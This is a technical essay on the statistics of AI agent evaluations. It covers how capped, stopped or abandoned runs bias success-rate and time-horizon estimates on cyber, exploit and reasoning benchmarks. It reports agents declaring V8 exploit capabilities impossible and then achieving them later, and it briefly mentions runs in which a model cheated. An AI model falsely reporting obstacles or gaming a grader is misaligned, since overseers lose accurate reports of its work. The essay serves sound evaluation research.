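Drug researchers have used real data to measure how much such choices matter. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, re-analysed 186 types of side effect from 17 trials. Their standard was an Aalen–Johansen estimate that counted death as a competing event, along with anything else in the course of the disease or treatment that ended the recording of side effects, such as stopping the drug. The Kaplan–Meier estimates were on average 21% higher than the standard. Simple proportions, which count every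 patient without a recorded side effect as free of it, were only about 3% lower. The proportions did well because most patients had a competing event before censoring could affect them, and Stegherr and colleagues advise against relying on them in general. When they counted only death as a competing event, the Aalen–Johansen estimate rose by an average of 17%.

Some individual differences are much larger than the averages. For one side effect, which occurred in 3 of 274 patients, the simple proportion is 1.1%, the Aalen–Johansen estimate 3.7% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate 20.8%.

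European drug labels also use thresholds, with side effects classed as "very common" at 10% or more and "common" between 1% and 10%. Compared with the standard, the Kaplan–Meier method put 16 of the 186 side effects in a higher category, while simple proportions changed the category of only two. For one side effect, with 63% of patients censored, the simple proportion was 5.9% and the standard estimate was 10.9%, so using the proportion would class it as "common" instead of "very common".

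### Right, wrong or unfinished

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the theory of competing events to language models, with tokens in place of time. Its framework, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), treats correct and incorrect answers as competing events, and a response that reaches the token limit as right-censored. Ten versions of the open Qwen and Gemma models each attempted 2,787 competition problems from the MATH dataset ten times, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens per response. Of the 278,700 responses, 3.42% hit the limit.

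One question was to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. In one attempt, a Qwen model correctly answered 97 after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it ran out of tokens while still trying small primes.

The model behind CRATER has two hazards. The hazard $h_1(t)$ is the rate at which responses still unfinished after $t$ tokens finish correctly, and $h_2(t)$ is the rate at which they finish incorrectly. If response $i$ has recorded length $\tilde T_i$ and outcome $\Delta_i$ (1 for correct, 2 for incorrect, 0 for unfinished), the likelihood is

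$$L=\prod_{i} h_1(\tilde T_i)^{\mathbf 1(\Delta_i=1)}\;h_2(\tilde T_i)^{\mathbf 1(\Delta_i=2)}\;\exp\!\left[-\int_0^{\tilde T_i}\{h_1(u)+h_2(u)\}\,du\right].$$

For an unfinished response, both hazard factors equal 1 and only the exponential remains. This is the probability that a response is still unfinished at the limit. The response thus adds information about how long answers take, and the likelihood does not treat it as either right or wrong. The probability of a correct answer within $t$ tokens is

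$$F_1(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du,$$

where $S(u)$ is the probability that a response is unfinished at $u$. The same formula with $h_2$ gives the probability of an incorrect answer, and the three probabilities always sum to 1.

Jiang and colleagues let the hazards depend on the question's content, the model and the number of tokens used. They fitted the hazards on 1,400 questions and tested the predictions on the other 1,387. Across all budgets, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.0910. It rose to 0.0973 when they removed the information about the question and to 0.0939 when they kept the hazards constant over the budget. For every model, the hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell, so responses that had already run for a long time finished correctly at a lower rate. Treating capped responses like fresh attempts would therefore be too optimistic.

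Their counts for the test questions also show that a pooling rule can favour one model over another. The percentages below follow from the published counts, with 13,870 responses per model:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Success if unfinished = failure | Success if unfinished = excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |
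| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3% | 97.6% |

The choice of pooling rule makes almost no difference for Qwen2.5, whose failures are nearly all wrong answers. But Qwen3.5 9B mostly fails by running out of tokens, so excluding unfinished responses raises its estimate by 9.5 points and puts it marginally ahead of Gemma4 31B. The rule would also determine whether the two models fall on the same side of a 95% threshold.

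Jiang and colleagues tested two uses of the fitted model. One was routing, choosing a model and a token limit for each question before generating an answer. Always using Gemma4 31B with the full limit answered 97.30% of questions correctly. CRATER's choices answered 96.42% correctly at 53.39% lower cost, under hypothetical prices based mainly on model size. A simpler method, which predicted each result from similar questions, answered 96.41% correctly and saved 43.95%. CRATER usually chose the full limit, so the savings are weak evidence about the value of predicting success at smaller token limits.

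The other use was predicting pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The obvious formula is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that a single attempt at the question succeeds. With 512 tokens per attempt, it predicted that ten attempts would include a success 90.1% of the time, but the observed figure was 51.4%. The formula overestimates because questions with the same predicted $p$ differ in real difficulty. If a model always solves half of such questions and never solves the rest, $p$ is 50% and the formula gives 99.9% for ten attempts, while the true figure stays at 50%. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this by letting the true success rate vary around the prediction according to a beta distribution, which lowered the prediction to 52.1%. Across all budgets and numbers of attempts, the corrected predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average,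 compared with 6.4 when the hazards stayed constant over the budget.

An evaluator who wants to know whether an attacker with many attempts would succeed faces the same problem, and CRATER's correction may help. Its treatment of censoring is less useful. All the unfinished responses stopped at the same limit, so the share of correct answers within any smaller budget can be counted directly, without a survival method. CRATER adds predictions for new questions and a smooth curve across budgets, but it makes no predictions beyond 4,096 tokens. For instance, it cannot estimate how many of Qwen3.5's 1,350 unfinished responses would have been correct with a limit of 8,192.

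Jiang and colleagues tested models on mathematics questions, not dangerous capabilities. The models answered in a single response, without tools, and a wrong answer ended the attempt. In a capture-the-flag run where the agent can continue after submitting a wrong flag, a wrong submission would not be a competing event. Modeling refusals would require a third hazard.

### Agents that stop because they are stuck

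The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who drop out at a given point are as likely to have a later event as those who remain (Clark et al.). Informative stopping, as when an agent quits because it is stuck, breaks this assumption.

Doctors face the same problem when patients leave a study because of how their treatment is going. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how patients whose drug is not working well are more likely to stop taking it, and also more likely to move to another hospital, where the researchers lose track of them. The patients who remain therefore make the drug look better than it is.

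If stuck agents quit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high. In the ten-run example, the four stopped runs count as 1.44 successes. If their true chance of success were half the estimated chance, they should count as 0.72, and the success rate would be 37.2%. The estimate can also be too low. An agent close to breaking into a simulated server may crash the simulation, and such a run was more likely to succeed than the runs that continued.

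Statisticians try to repair this by reweighting, a method they call inverse probability of censoring weighting. They predict from recorded information how likely each run was to stop, and give more weight to the runs that continued despite a high risk of stopping. If $\hat p_k$ is the predicted chance that a run stops in interval $k$, given that it was still going, a run that is still going after interval $v$ gets the weight

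$$W_v=\prod_{k=1}^{v}\frac{1}{1-\hat p_k},$$

as *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out.

Say the software flags any run that repeats the same commands during its first million tokens. It flags the two runs that stopped at 3 million tokens, the one that stopped at 5 million and two of the three that reached the cap. The five unflagged runs are the three successes, the stop at 1 million and the other run that reached the cap. Only one of the five stopped early, so the other four each get a weight of 5/4. Of the five flagged runs, three stopped, so the two that reached the cap get a weight of 5/2 each, and neither succeeded. The estimated success rate is

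$$\frac{3\times 1.25}{10}=37.5\%,$$

down from 44.4%, because the weighting no longer gives the looping runs the prospects of the healthy ones.

This weighting works only if the flag captures the connection between stopping and success. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that the weights require data on the common causes of censoring and outcome, and that these data are often missing for people who dropped out. Agent logs are more complete than most medical records, since they contain every command up to the stop. But two runs can look equally healthy in the log when only one agent has worked out how to proceed. If that agent continues and the other quits, no weight based on the log will correct the estimate.

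Weighting also needs some runs of each kind to continue. If the two flagged runs that reached the cap had also quit, no flagged run would be left to represent the rest. *Training-set conditionally valid prediction sets with right-censored data* states the general condition that every group must have some chance of staying under observation up to the time of interest, because otherwise the data cannot provide enough information about that group. When that chance is small but not zero, a few runs carry very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

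### Choosing at random which runs continue

An evaluator who randomly chooses which runs continue knows the weights exactly. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this idea in a method called PROBE. Before each task, PROBE predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The bound should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%, and PROBE adjusts it as results come in. But agent runs are expensive, and if a run stops before reaching the bound, the evaluator can't tell whether the bound was high enough. Lotan and colleagues point out that counting all such runs as misses makes the bounds too cautious, while ignoring the hidden misses makes them fail too often.

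PROBE therefore runs task $t$ up to its bound with a known probability $\pi_t$, and otherwise spends nothing on it. When it finds a miss, it counts the miss as $1/\pi_t$ misses. If the chance of running the task was one in four, each miss that PROBE finds stands for itself and, on average, three that it did not see. The expected count is then correct, but the individual results jump between zero and large numbers. To steady them, PROBE adds a term based on $\rho_t$, its own prediction of the chance of a miss:

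$$\tilde e_t=\frac{\text{miss}_t}{\pi_t}+\rho_t\left(1-\frac{\text{run}_t}{\pi_t}\right),$$

where $\text{run}_t$ is 1 if PROBE ran the task up to the bound and 0 if it did not, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if it ran the task and found a miss. The added term averages zero whatever the value of $\rho_t$, so a bad prediction makes the estimate noisier without making it biased.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on medical search queries, using 1,000 tasks in sequence and an average budget of 25 interactions per task. They aimed for bounds that hold 90% of the time, and PROBE's bounds came close to that rate. Uncorrected predictions held less often, while a simpler weighting method gave bounds that held more often but were much looser. They found the same pattern for software engineering tasks, although there they predicted the length of the agent's logged run rather than the time to a verified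 success. Their guarantee covers the average over all tasks, so the bounds could still be poor for one kind of task.

The evaluator could apply the same principle to the ten runs by picking two of the four early stops at random and resuming them to 10 million tokens. Each resumed run would count as two stopped runs, so the estimate would be 30% if neither succeeded, 50% if one did and 70% if both did. This estimate is correct on average over the random choice, whatever made the agents stop. But with only two resumed runs it is very imprecise, and like any result from resumed sessions, it applies to an agent that is made to continue.

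### When no run succeeds

If no run succeeds, the pooling rules no longer disagree about the estimate. Counting stops as failures, excluding early stops and the Kaplan–Meier method all give 0%, and the usual standard error for the Kaplan–Meier estimate is also zero. The useful figure is then the highest success rate that the results leave plausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ complete runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

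$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If 30 complete runs produce no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 9.5%. If only 10 of the 30 runs are complete and the evaluator excludes the rest, the limit is 25.9%. If the policy threshold is a success rate of 10%, 30 complete runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model is below it, but 10 are not. An evaluator who counts the 20 incomplete runs as failures will still report 9.5%, as if all 30 runs had been complete.

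The weights from dose-finding trials give an intermediate figure. If all 20 incomplete runs stopped halfway through the budget for unrelated reasons, and successes are equally likely at any point in it, each of those runs contributes a factor of $1-p/2$. Solving $(1-p)^{10}(1-p/2)^{20}=0.05$ gives a limit of 14.2%. If successes tend to come late, as they may on hard tasks, the halfway runs provide less evidence and the limit moves back towards 25.9%.

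If we assume nothing about the 20 incomplete runs, all of them might have succeeded, so the success rate in this sample could have been as high as 67%. To get the upper limit below 10% from complete runs alone, the evaluator needs at least 29 of them, which takes about 87 attempts if only a third of runs finish. If a report gives "0 successes in 30 runs" but not how many were complete, readers can't tell which of these limits applies.

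## Experiments that raise the budget or repeat stopped runs

Every pooling rule depends on a guess about how the incomplete runs would have ended. Researchers can replace part of that guess with data by raising the cap, or by repeating or resuming the runs that stopped. The measured gains range from almost nothing to a doubling of the score, depending on the tasks, the model and why the runs stopped.

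### Scores at larger budgets

The largest of these experiments is the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues. They tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times with only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The study also uses earlier AISI results from two sets of cyber tasks, the capture-the-flag suite (ten models) and The Last Ones (five models), for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks.

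The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. To keep agents working for that long on the five main benchmarks, the scaffold replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary when the conversation grew too long. After each answer, it prompted the agent to improve the answer or try something else. A run ended when the agent was told its answer was right, when it ran out of tokens, or when a second model flagged the agent as repeating itself.

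To apply their plateau rule to a curve of cumulative success, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score $y$ at the cap $B$ with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

A curve counts as flat if $g_{\text{cap}}$, its growth per tenfold increase in tokens, is below 1 percentage point. A curve that climbs from 40% at half the cap to 41% at the cap is still rising, because its $g_{\text{cap}}$ is 3.3 percentage points.

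They also measured how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically use and their own cap. The last column below shows that gain as an average per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | 1 point |
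| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Scores on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, rose little in absolute terms, but its budget cap was only 1.4 times the top of the typical range. All six models were still improving at that cap, as on the capture-the-flag suite. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, one model was still improving at the cap without feedback, and two were still improving with feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and HealthBench scores were flat for every model.

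On small benchmarks, a single result can determine whether the plateau rule classifies a curve as rising. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, so each curve is based on 60 runs, and one success in the second half of the budget is enough. On The Last Ones, each model made five runs, so one extra step in one run between 50 and 100 million tokens raises the average by 0.6 points. That equals 2.1 points per tenfold increase in budget, which is also enough. The two models that levelled off therefore gained no steps in any run over that range. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

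Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic when the task itself provides it. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but someone who follows a model's advice on a biological experiment may wait weeks to find out. AISI collected all of the cyber results with feedback, so these results don't show how steep the curves would be without it.

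### Two figures for the same software benchmarks

In its post about this research, AISI says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This figure and the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are measured from different starting points, so they do not necessarily conflict.

The TerminalBench leaderboard limits runs by clock time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used by those times. This gave a range of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the gain from the top of that range. The 1.3 points are therefore the models' gain between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, whereas AISI's 25% covers everything from 1 million upwards.

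For SWE-Bench Pro, the two measurements do not overlap. Its published limits of 50 to 250 turns correspond to 0.5 million to 16 million tokens, so the gain of 0.3 points comes entirely from budgets above 16 million, beyond the range of AISI's comparison.

The lower starting point is more relevant to most TerminalBench results because the benchmark's median time limit is 15 minutes and only the longest limit is 3.3 hours. An evaluator who used the published limits would therefore miss much more than 1.3 points. The size of the shortfall is less clear because AISI does not specify whether its 25% means percentage points or a relative increase.

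### The flat curve on HealthBench

HealthBench is the clearest example of a benchmark where more tokens did not help. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. All six models' scores had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

However, almost none of the runs used the larger budget. The second model stopped every HealthBench run for repetition without feedback, and 99.5% of them with feedback. The curve is flat at 5 million tokens because hardly any agents were still working by then. It shows that agents run out of new answers early, but not what they would do with 5 million tokens if they were kept from repeating themselves.

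When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one answer scoring above the median rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. The plateau therefore applies within one long conversation and does not limit an attacker who starts again. The attacker would still need a way to recognise the best of the ten answers.

The same check is useful for other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, about nine of 3,000 runs used all their tokens. The plateau rule covers the second half of the budget, where very few runs were left, and two late successes are enough for a model's curve to count as rising. That may be why the results for this benchmark look irregular. Many more runs were right-censored on TerminalBench, where 13.2% of runs with feedback and 34.5% of runs without it used the whole budget. TerminalBench was also the only main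 benchmark on which every curve was still rising.

### Late successes on cyber tasks

AISI had found signs of the problem in a smaller experiment. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens and were solved only when the budget was raised to 50 million.

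Late successes on 8% of tasks can raise the average success rate by much less than 8 points. If a model makes five attempts at each task and succeeds only once on each of these tasks, they add 1.6 points to its average. They would add the full 8 points only if it succeeded on every attempt. Late successes can therefore show that a model is able to do a task while barely changing its score, and a policy threshold may depend on either the score or whether the model can do the task at all.

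AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens per run. Such a projection is unreliable without testing, because a curve that rises steadily up to 50 million tokens can still level off at 60 million.

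Individual runs were cheap at the 50-million-token limit, costing AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from the number of runs, since each estimate needs several attempts at each of many tasks.

To limit the cost, Irregular proposed that evaluators calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that still fail. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

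This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can stop an evaluation too early to estimate a threshold. If every run in AISI's illustration used its whole budget, each success would take 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. But the smaller budget misses five sixths of the successes found at the larger one.

In both this experiment and the later study, newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. An evaluator who uses an older model to set the weights for capped runs will therefore tend to underestimate how much a newer model could still gain. The pattern does not hold on every task, and AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

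### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens that agents needed with the time that a skilled human would need. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of its own, it took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship was roughly a power law,

$$N \approx c\,T^{\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the human time, $N$ is the number of tokens in that cheapest run, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

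Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.85. A four-hour task then needs at least 6.5 million, and a 20-hour task about 25 million. With a cap of 10 million, an agent can finish tasks of up to about six and a half hours. It will fail every longer task, however capable it is, but still gets a full attempt at the short ones. The Last Ones, a 20-hour task that no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens, fits this pattern.

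The exact slope is uncertain, partly because the data are biased in two opposite directions. The comparison includes a task only if some agent solved it within its budget, so long tasks that need more tokens than any cap allowed are missing. This makes the line look flatter than it is. Agents also solve short tasks far more often, so the successful run that used the fewest tokens is the best of many on a short task but may be the only one on a long task. This makes the line look steeper. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only for software and cyber tasks.

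The direction of the effect is still enough to distort a pooled score. Incomplete runs are concentrated among the longest tasks, so excluding them leaves mostly short tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the success rates at the task lengths that determine a time horizon. AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks grow severalfold when the cap rises from 2.5 to 50 million tokens.

### Two models that fail in different ways

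A larger cap can help only if the old cap stopped the run. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, compared two open models, which they call Model E and Model F, that fail in very different ways. Each model made ten attempts at each of 40 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

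On Cybench, Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed runs. Model F did so in only 19%, because it usually called a tool for giving up long before it reached the limit. Model E kept repeating itself and gained almost nothing when the testers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, so most of its runs that hit the limit would probably have failed with more tokens too. The testers have no Cybench results for Model F at 5 million tokens.

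When evaluators exclude capped runs, a model's score can depend heavily on why its runs stop. Suppose, for illustration, that Models E and F each succeed in 10% of their runs. If the evaluator drops the runs that hit the cap, Model E's score rises to 37% and Model F's to 12%. Model E then looks about three times as capable as Model F only because more of its failed runs hit the cap.

Model E's flat result may conflict only slightly with AISI's rising curves. The AISI study used stronger models and much larger budgets, and a single doubling of the budget is a weak test. With 400 runs at each limit and success rates near 10%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain of 2 or 3 points.

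### Repeating failed runs

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined a larger collection of failures. They tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. Each run was limited to $3 and 30 rounds of work directed by a planning model.

Of the 852 failed runs, 50% exhausted the budget, 25% ended when the model gave up, 19% reached the limit on planning rounds, 4% ended in tool errors, and 2% timed out or were killed. The reasons for failure varied widely by model. GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 exhausted its budget in 95%. A rule for incomplete runs that ignores these reasons will treat models differently, as it did with Models E and F.

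Benkraouda and colleagues then changed the setting that seemed to have stopped each group of runs and counted how many of the failed challenges the model now solved. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Change | Model | Earlier failures | Now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget raised from $3 to $5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| Budget raised from $3 to $5 | GPT-5 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
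| Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | GPT-5 | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Prompt to persist | GPT-5.3 Codex | 47 | 7 (15%) |
| Prompt to persist, with giving up ruled out | GPT-5.3 Codex | 41 | 4 (10%) |

Most of the runs that still failed either also used up the larger allowance or reached another limit. Codex, for example, stopped giving up and reached the limit on planning rounds instead. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents had hit a "competence wall" and that resources were not the main constraint.

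The evidence for this is stronger in the logs than in the table. On the harder of the two sets of challenges, the model recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of the successful runs and 46% of the failed ones. Both groups did about equally well at the earlier stages. In most of the failed runs, the model mapped the program but did not understand it, and raising the budget by another $2 may not fix that.

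But the budget increase from $3 to $5 was also small. Opus 4.7 solved 62.4% of tasks, or 53 of 85 runs. Four more successes would raise that to 67.1%, a gain of 4.7 points from a budget only 1.7 times as large. If gains scaled with the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase would add about 21 points, which is steeper than the TerminalBench curve near its cap. A rescue rate of 14% therefore does not show that the agents had reached their limit.

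The four successes with the larger budget don't show that the extra money helped, either, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try under identical conditions. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others. For Model E the number was 39. Intercode also supplied 27 of the challenges in Reveree. Since Benkraouda and colleagues made only one attempt in each setting, the four successes could reflect the larger budget, the second attempt, or both. Repeating some of the failed runs with $5 and others with the original $3 would separate the two effects.

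The samples would also have to be larger. With four successes in 28, a 95% confidence interval for the rescue rate runs from about 4% to 33%. With one success in nine, the upper bound is almost 50%.

The timing of successes also suggests that a long unfinished run is less likely to succeed than a fresh one, at least on tasks where a solution can be short. Across all models in Reveree, 70% of solutions came within two minutes and 85% within five, while failed runs typically took six to eight times as long as successful ones. This matches the declining rate of correct answers that Jiang and colleagues found on mathematics questions.

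### Making agents continue

Giving up is the hardest ending to interpret, because the agent itself judged that it should stop. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested that judgement directly. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which an agent has to show what an attacker could do with a known and already repaired flaw in V8, a JavaScript engine. The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, and the agent can submit its work for checking any number of times.

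Two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had up to 2,000 turns per run. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, typically to say that it has finished or that further progress is impossible. This rule ended 119 of DeepSeek's 123 runs and 114 of MiMo's 123 before they reached the turn limit.

Kang and colleagues then reran the tasks with software that prompted the model to keep working whenever it tried to stop. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 capabilities per run to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. These are separate sets of runs, so chance could explain part of the difference. Comparing each run before and after the model's first attempt to stop avoids that problem. DeepSeek demonstrated at least one new capability after that point in 53 of 116 runs, and MiMo did so in 22 of 41.

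Most of the gains came early. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 41.9% of its turns were further attempts to stop. Continuing also raised the average cost of a DeepSeek run from $0.21 to $3.36 on the 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved.

The agents were less likely to achieve a capability after declaring it impossible, but they sometimes still did. During long runs, the model periodically summarized its progress, and in these summaries it sometimes declared a capability impossible. Kang and colleagues had another model label 1,097 summaries, checked a sample of the labels by hand, and then compared runs on the same task. DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had declared impossible, while runs without such a declaration achieved the same capabilities 21.8% of the time. For MiMo,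 the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%.

An agent's declaration that something was impossible was thus associated with about half the usual chance of success. The true effect is probably smaller, because the comparison counts only successes after the declaration in runs that had one, but successes at any time in the others. In 43 cases for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo, the agent demonstrated a capability after declaring it impossible.

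Persistence looks much more effective in these results than in Reveree, where a prompt to persist turned 10% to 15% of failures into successes. Much of the difference arises because a Reveree run has to solve the whole challenge, while an ExploitBench run gets credit for each of 16 steps. Complete success remained uncommon on ExploitBench too. With the most effective method Kang and colleagues tried, DeepSeek reached the highest capability, running any program the attacker chooses, on two of the 21 tasks and MiMo on five.

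That method changed how the software condensed an agent's history. It raised DeepSeek's average on the 21 tasks from 5.95 capabilities to 6.65, at a lower cost than telling the agent to continue. So even the plateau after turn 600 depended on the scaffold. The improvement disappeared when Kang and colleagues condensed the history at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, with the new method scoring 5.49 and the simpler one 5.68. McFadyen and colleagues and Benkraouda and colleagues each used a single scaffold, so neither study can show how much its plateaus and rescue rates would change with another.

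### Effects on the pooling rules

In the ten-run example, three runs succeeded and four stopped early. Suppose the agents gave up in those four runs, and that 10% to 15% of such runs would have succeeded if the agents had been made to persist, as in Reveree. The four runs would then add 0.4 to 0.6 expected successes, giving an estimated success rate of 34% to 36%. This is much closer to the 30% obtained by counting them as failures than to the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 44.4%. Two of the four would have to succeed to reach the 50% threshold. In ExploitBench, about half of the runs made progress after the agent first tried to stop, so whether the threshold is reached could depend on whether it is defined by partial progress or complete success.

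The results from Kang and colleagues suggest that the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high when agents quit. Their comparison of impossibility judgements loosely supports the lower figure of 37.2%, which assumes that stopped runs had half the chance of success of those that continued. The Kaplan–Meier method remains reasonable for runs stopped by server crashes and other accidents, which these experiments did not study in detail.

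Excluding incomplete runs has little support. It favors models that fail slowly, such as Model E, and it removes the longest tasks from a suite whose tasks vary in length. It can also discard finished work, such as the answers that 13 of the 21 capped runs in *Agent in a Bottle* had delivered.

Reweighting requires a sign in the log that separates hopeless runs from promising ones, and command repetition is a plausible candidate. Benkraouda and colleagues found that, for every model, failed runs repeated commands more than successful ones did. A randomly chosen failed run was more repetitive than a randomly chosen successful one roughly 70% of the time, so repetition is a useful but far from decisive sign. The study measured repetition over whole runs, so an evaluator would need to check whether it predicts failure early enough to help.

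Bounds are the safest choice when nobody has repeated or resumed any runs, and these experiments can help narrow them. An evaluator could resume a random sample of the stopped runs and use the results to set separate upper bounds for runs where the agent quit and runs where it ran out of tokens.

Even a result of zero successes can mislead. Under the original stopping rule, MiMo never reached the highest ExploitBench capability in 63 runs on the 21 tasks. If an evaluator counts those as completed runs that failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on MiMo's success rate is 4.6%. When Kang and colleagues made MiMo continue and changed how it condensed its history, it reached that capability on five tasks, so in at least 5 of 63 runs (7.9%). The 4.6% limit was a fair estimate for an agent that is free to quit, but an attacker has no reason to let the agent quit.

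## Published threshold estimates recalculated under different rules

A time horizon combines runs on tasks of very different lengths, so an incomplete run can change the estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task. Two published calculations show how large the effect can be. METR calculated one model's horizon under three rules for runs in which the model had cheated, and AISI calculated cyber horizons at two token budgets.

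### METR's time-horizon model

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. As METR explained in March 2026, its model assumes that an AI's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled human needs, $h$ is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, so going from 1 to 2 hours counts as the same step as going from 8 to 16. The 50% time horizon is $h$ itself. Solving for $p=0.8$ gives the 80% horizon:

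$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, and they show how much the horizon shrinks when the required reliability rises.

To find $h$ and $\beta$ for one AI, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\sum_t w_t\bigl[S_t\log p(t)+(1-S_t)\log(1-p(t))\bigr].$$

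Here $S_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that passed. The weight $w_t$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same "family" of similar tasks, so a family of 16 tasks has as much influence as four unrelated ones. Every run counts as either a pass or a fail, so a run that hits its token limit without passing is treated the same as a wrong answer.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It randomly samples task families, allowing repeats, then samples tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the procedure many times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Every resample uses the original scores, so the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether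 the recorded failures were real.

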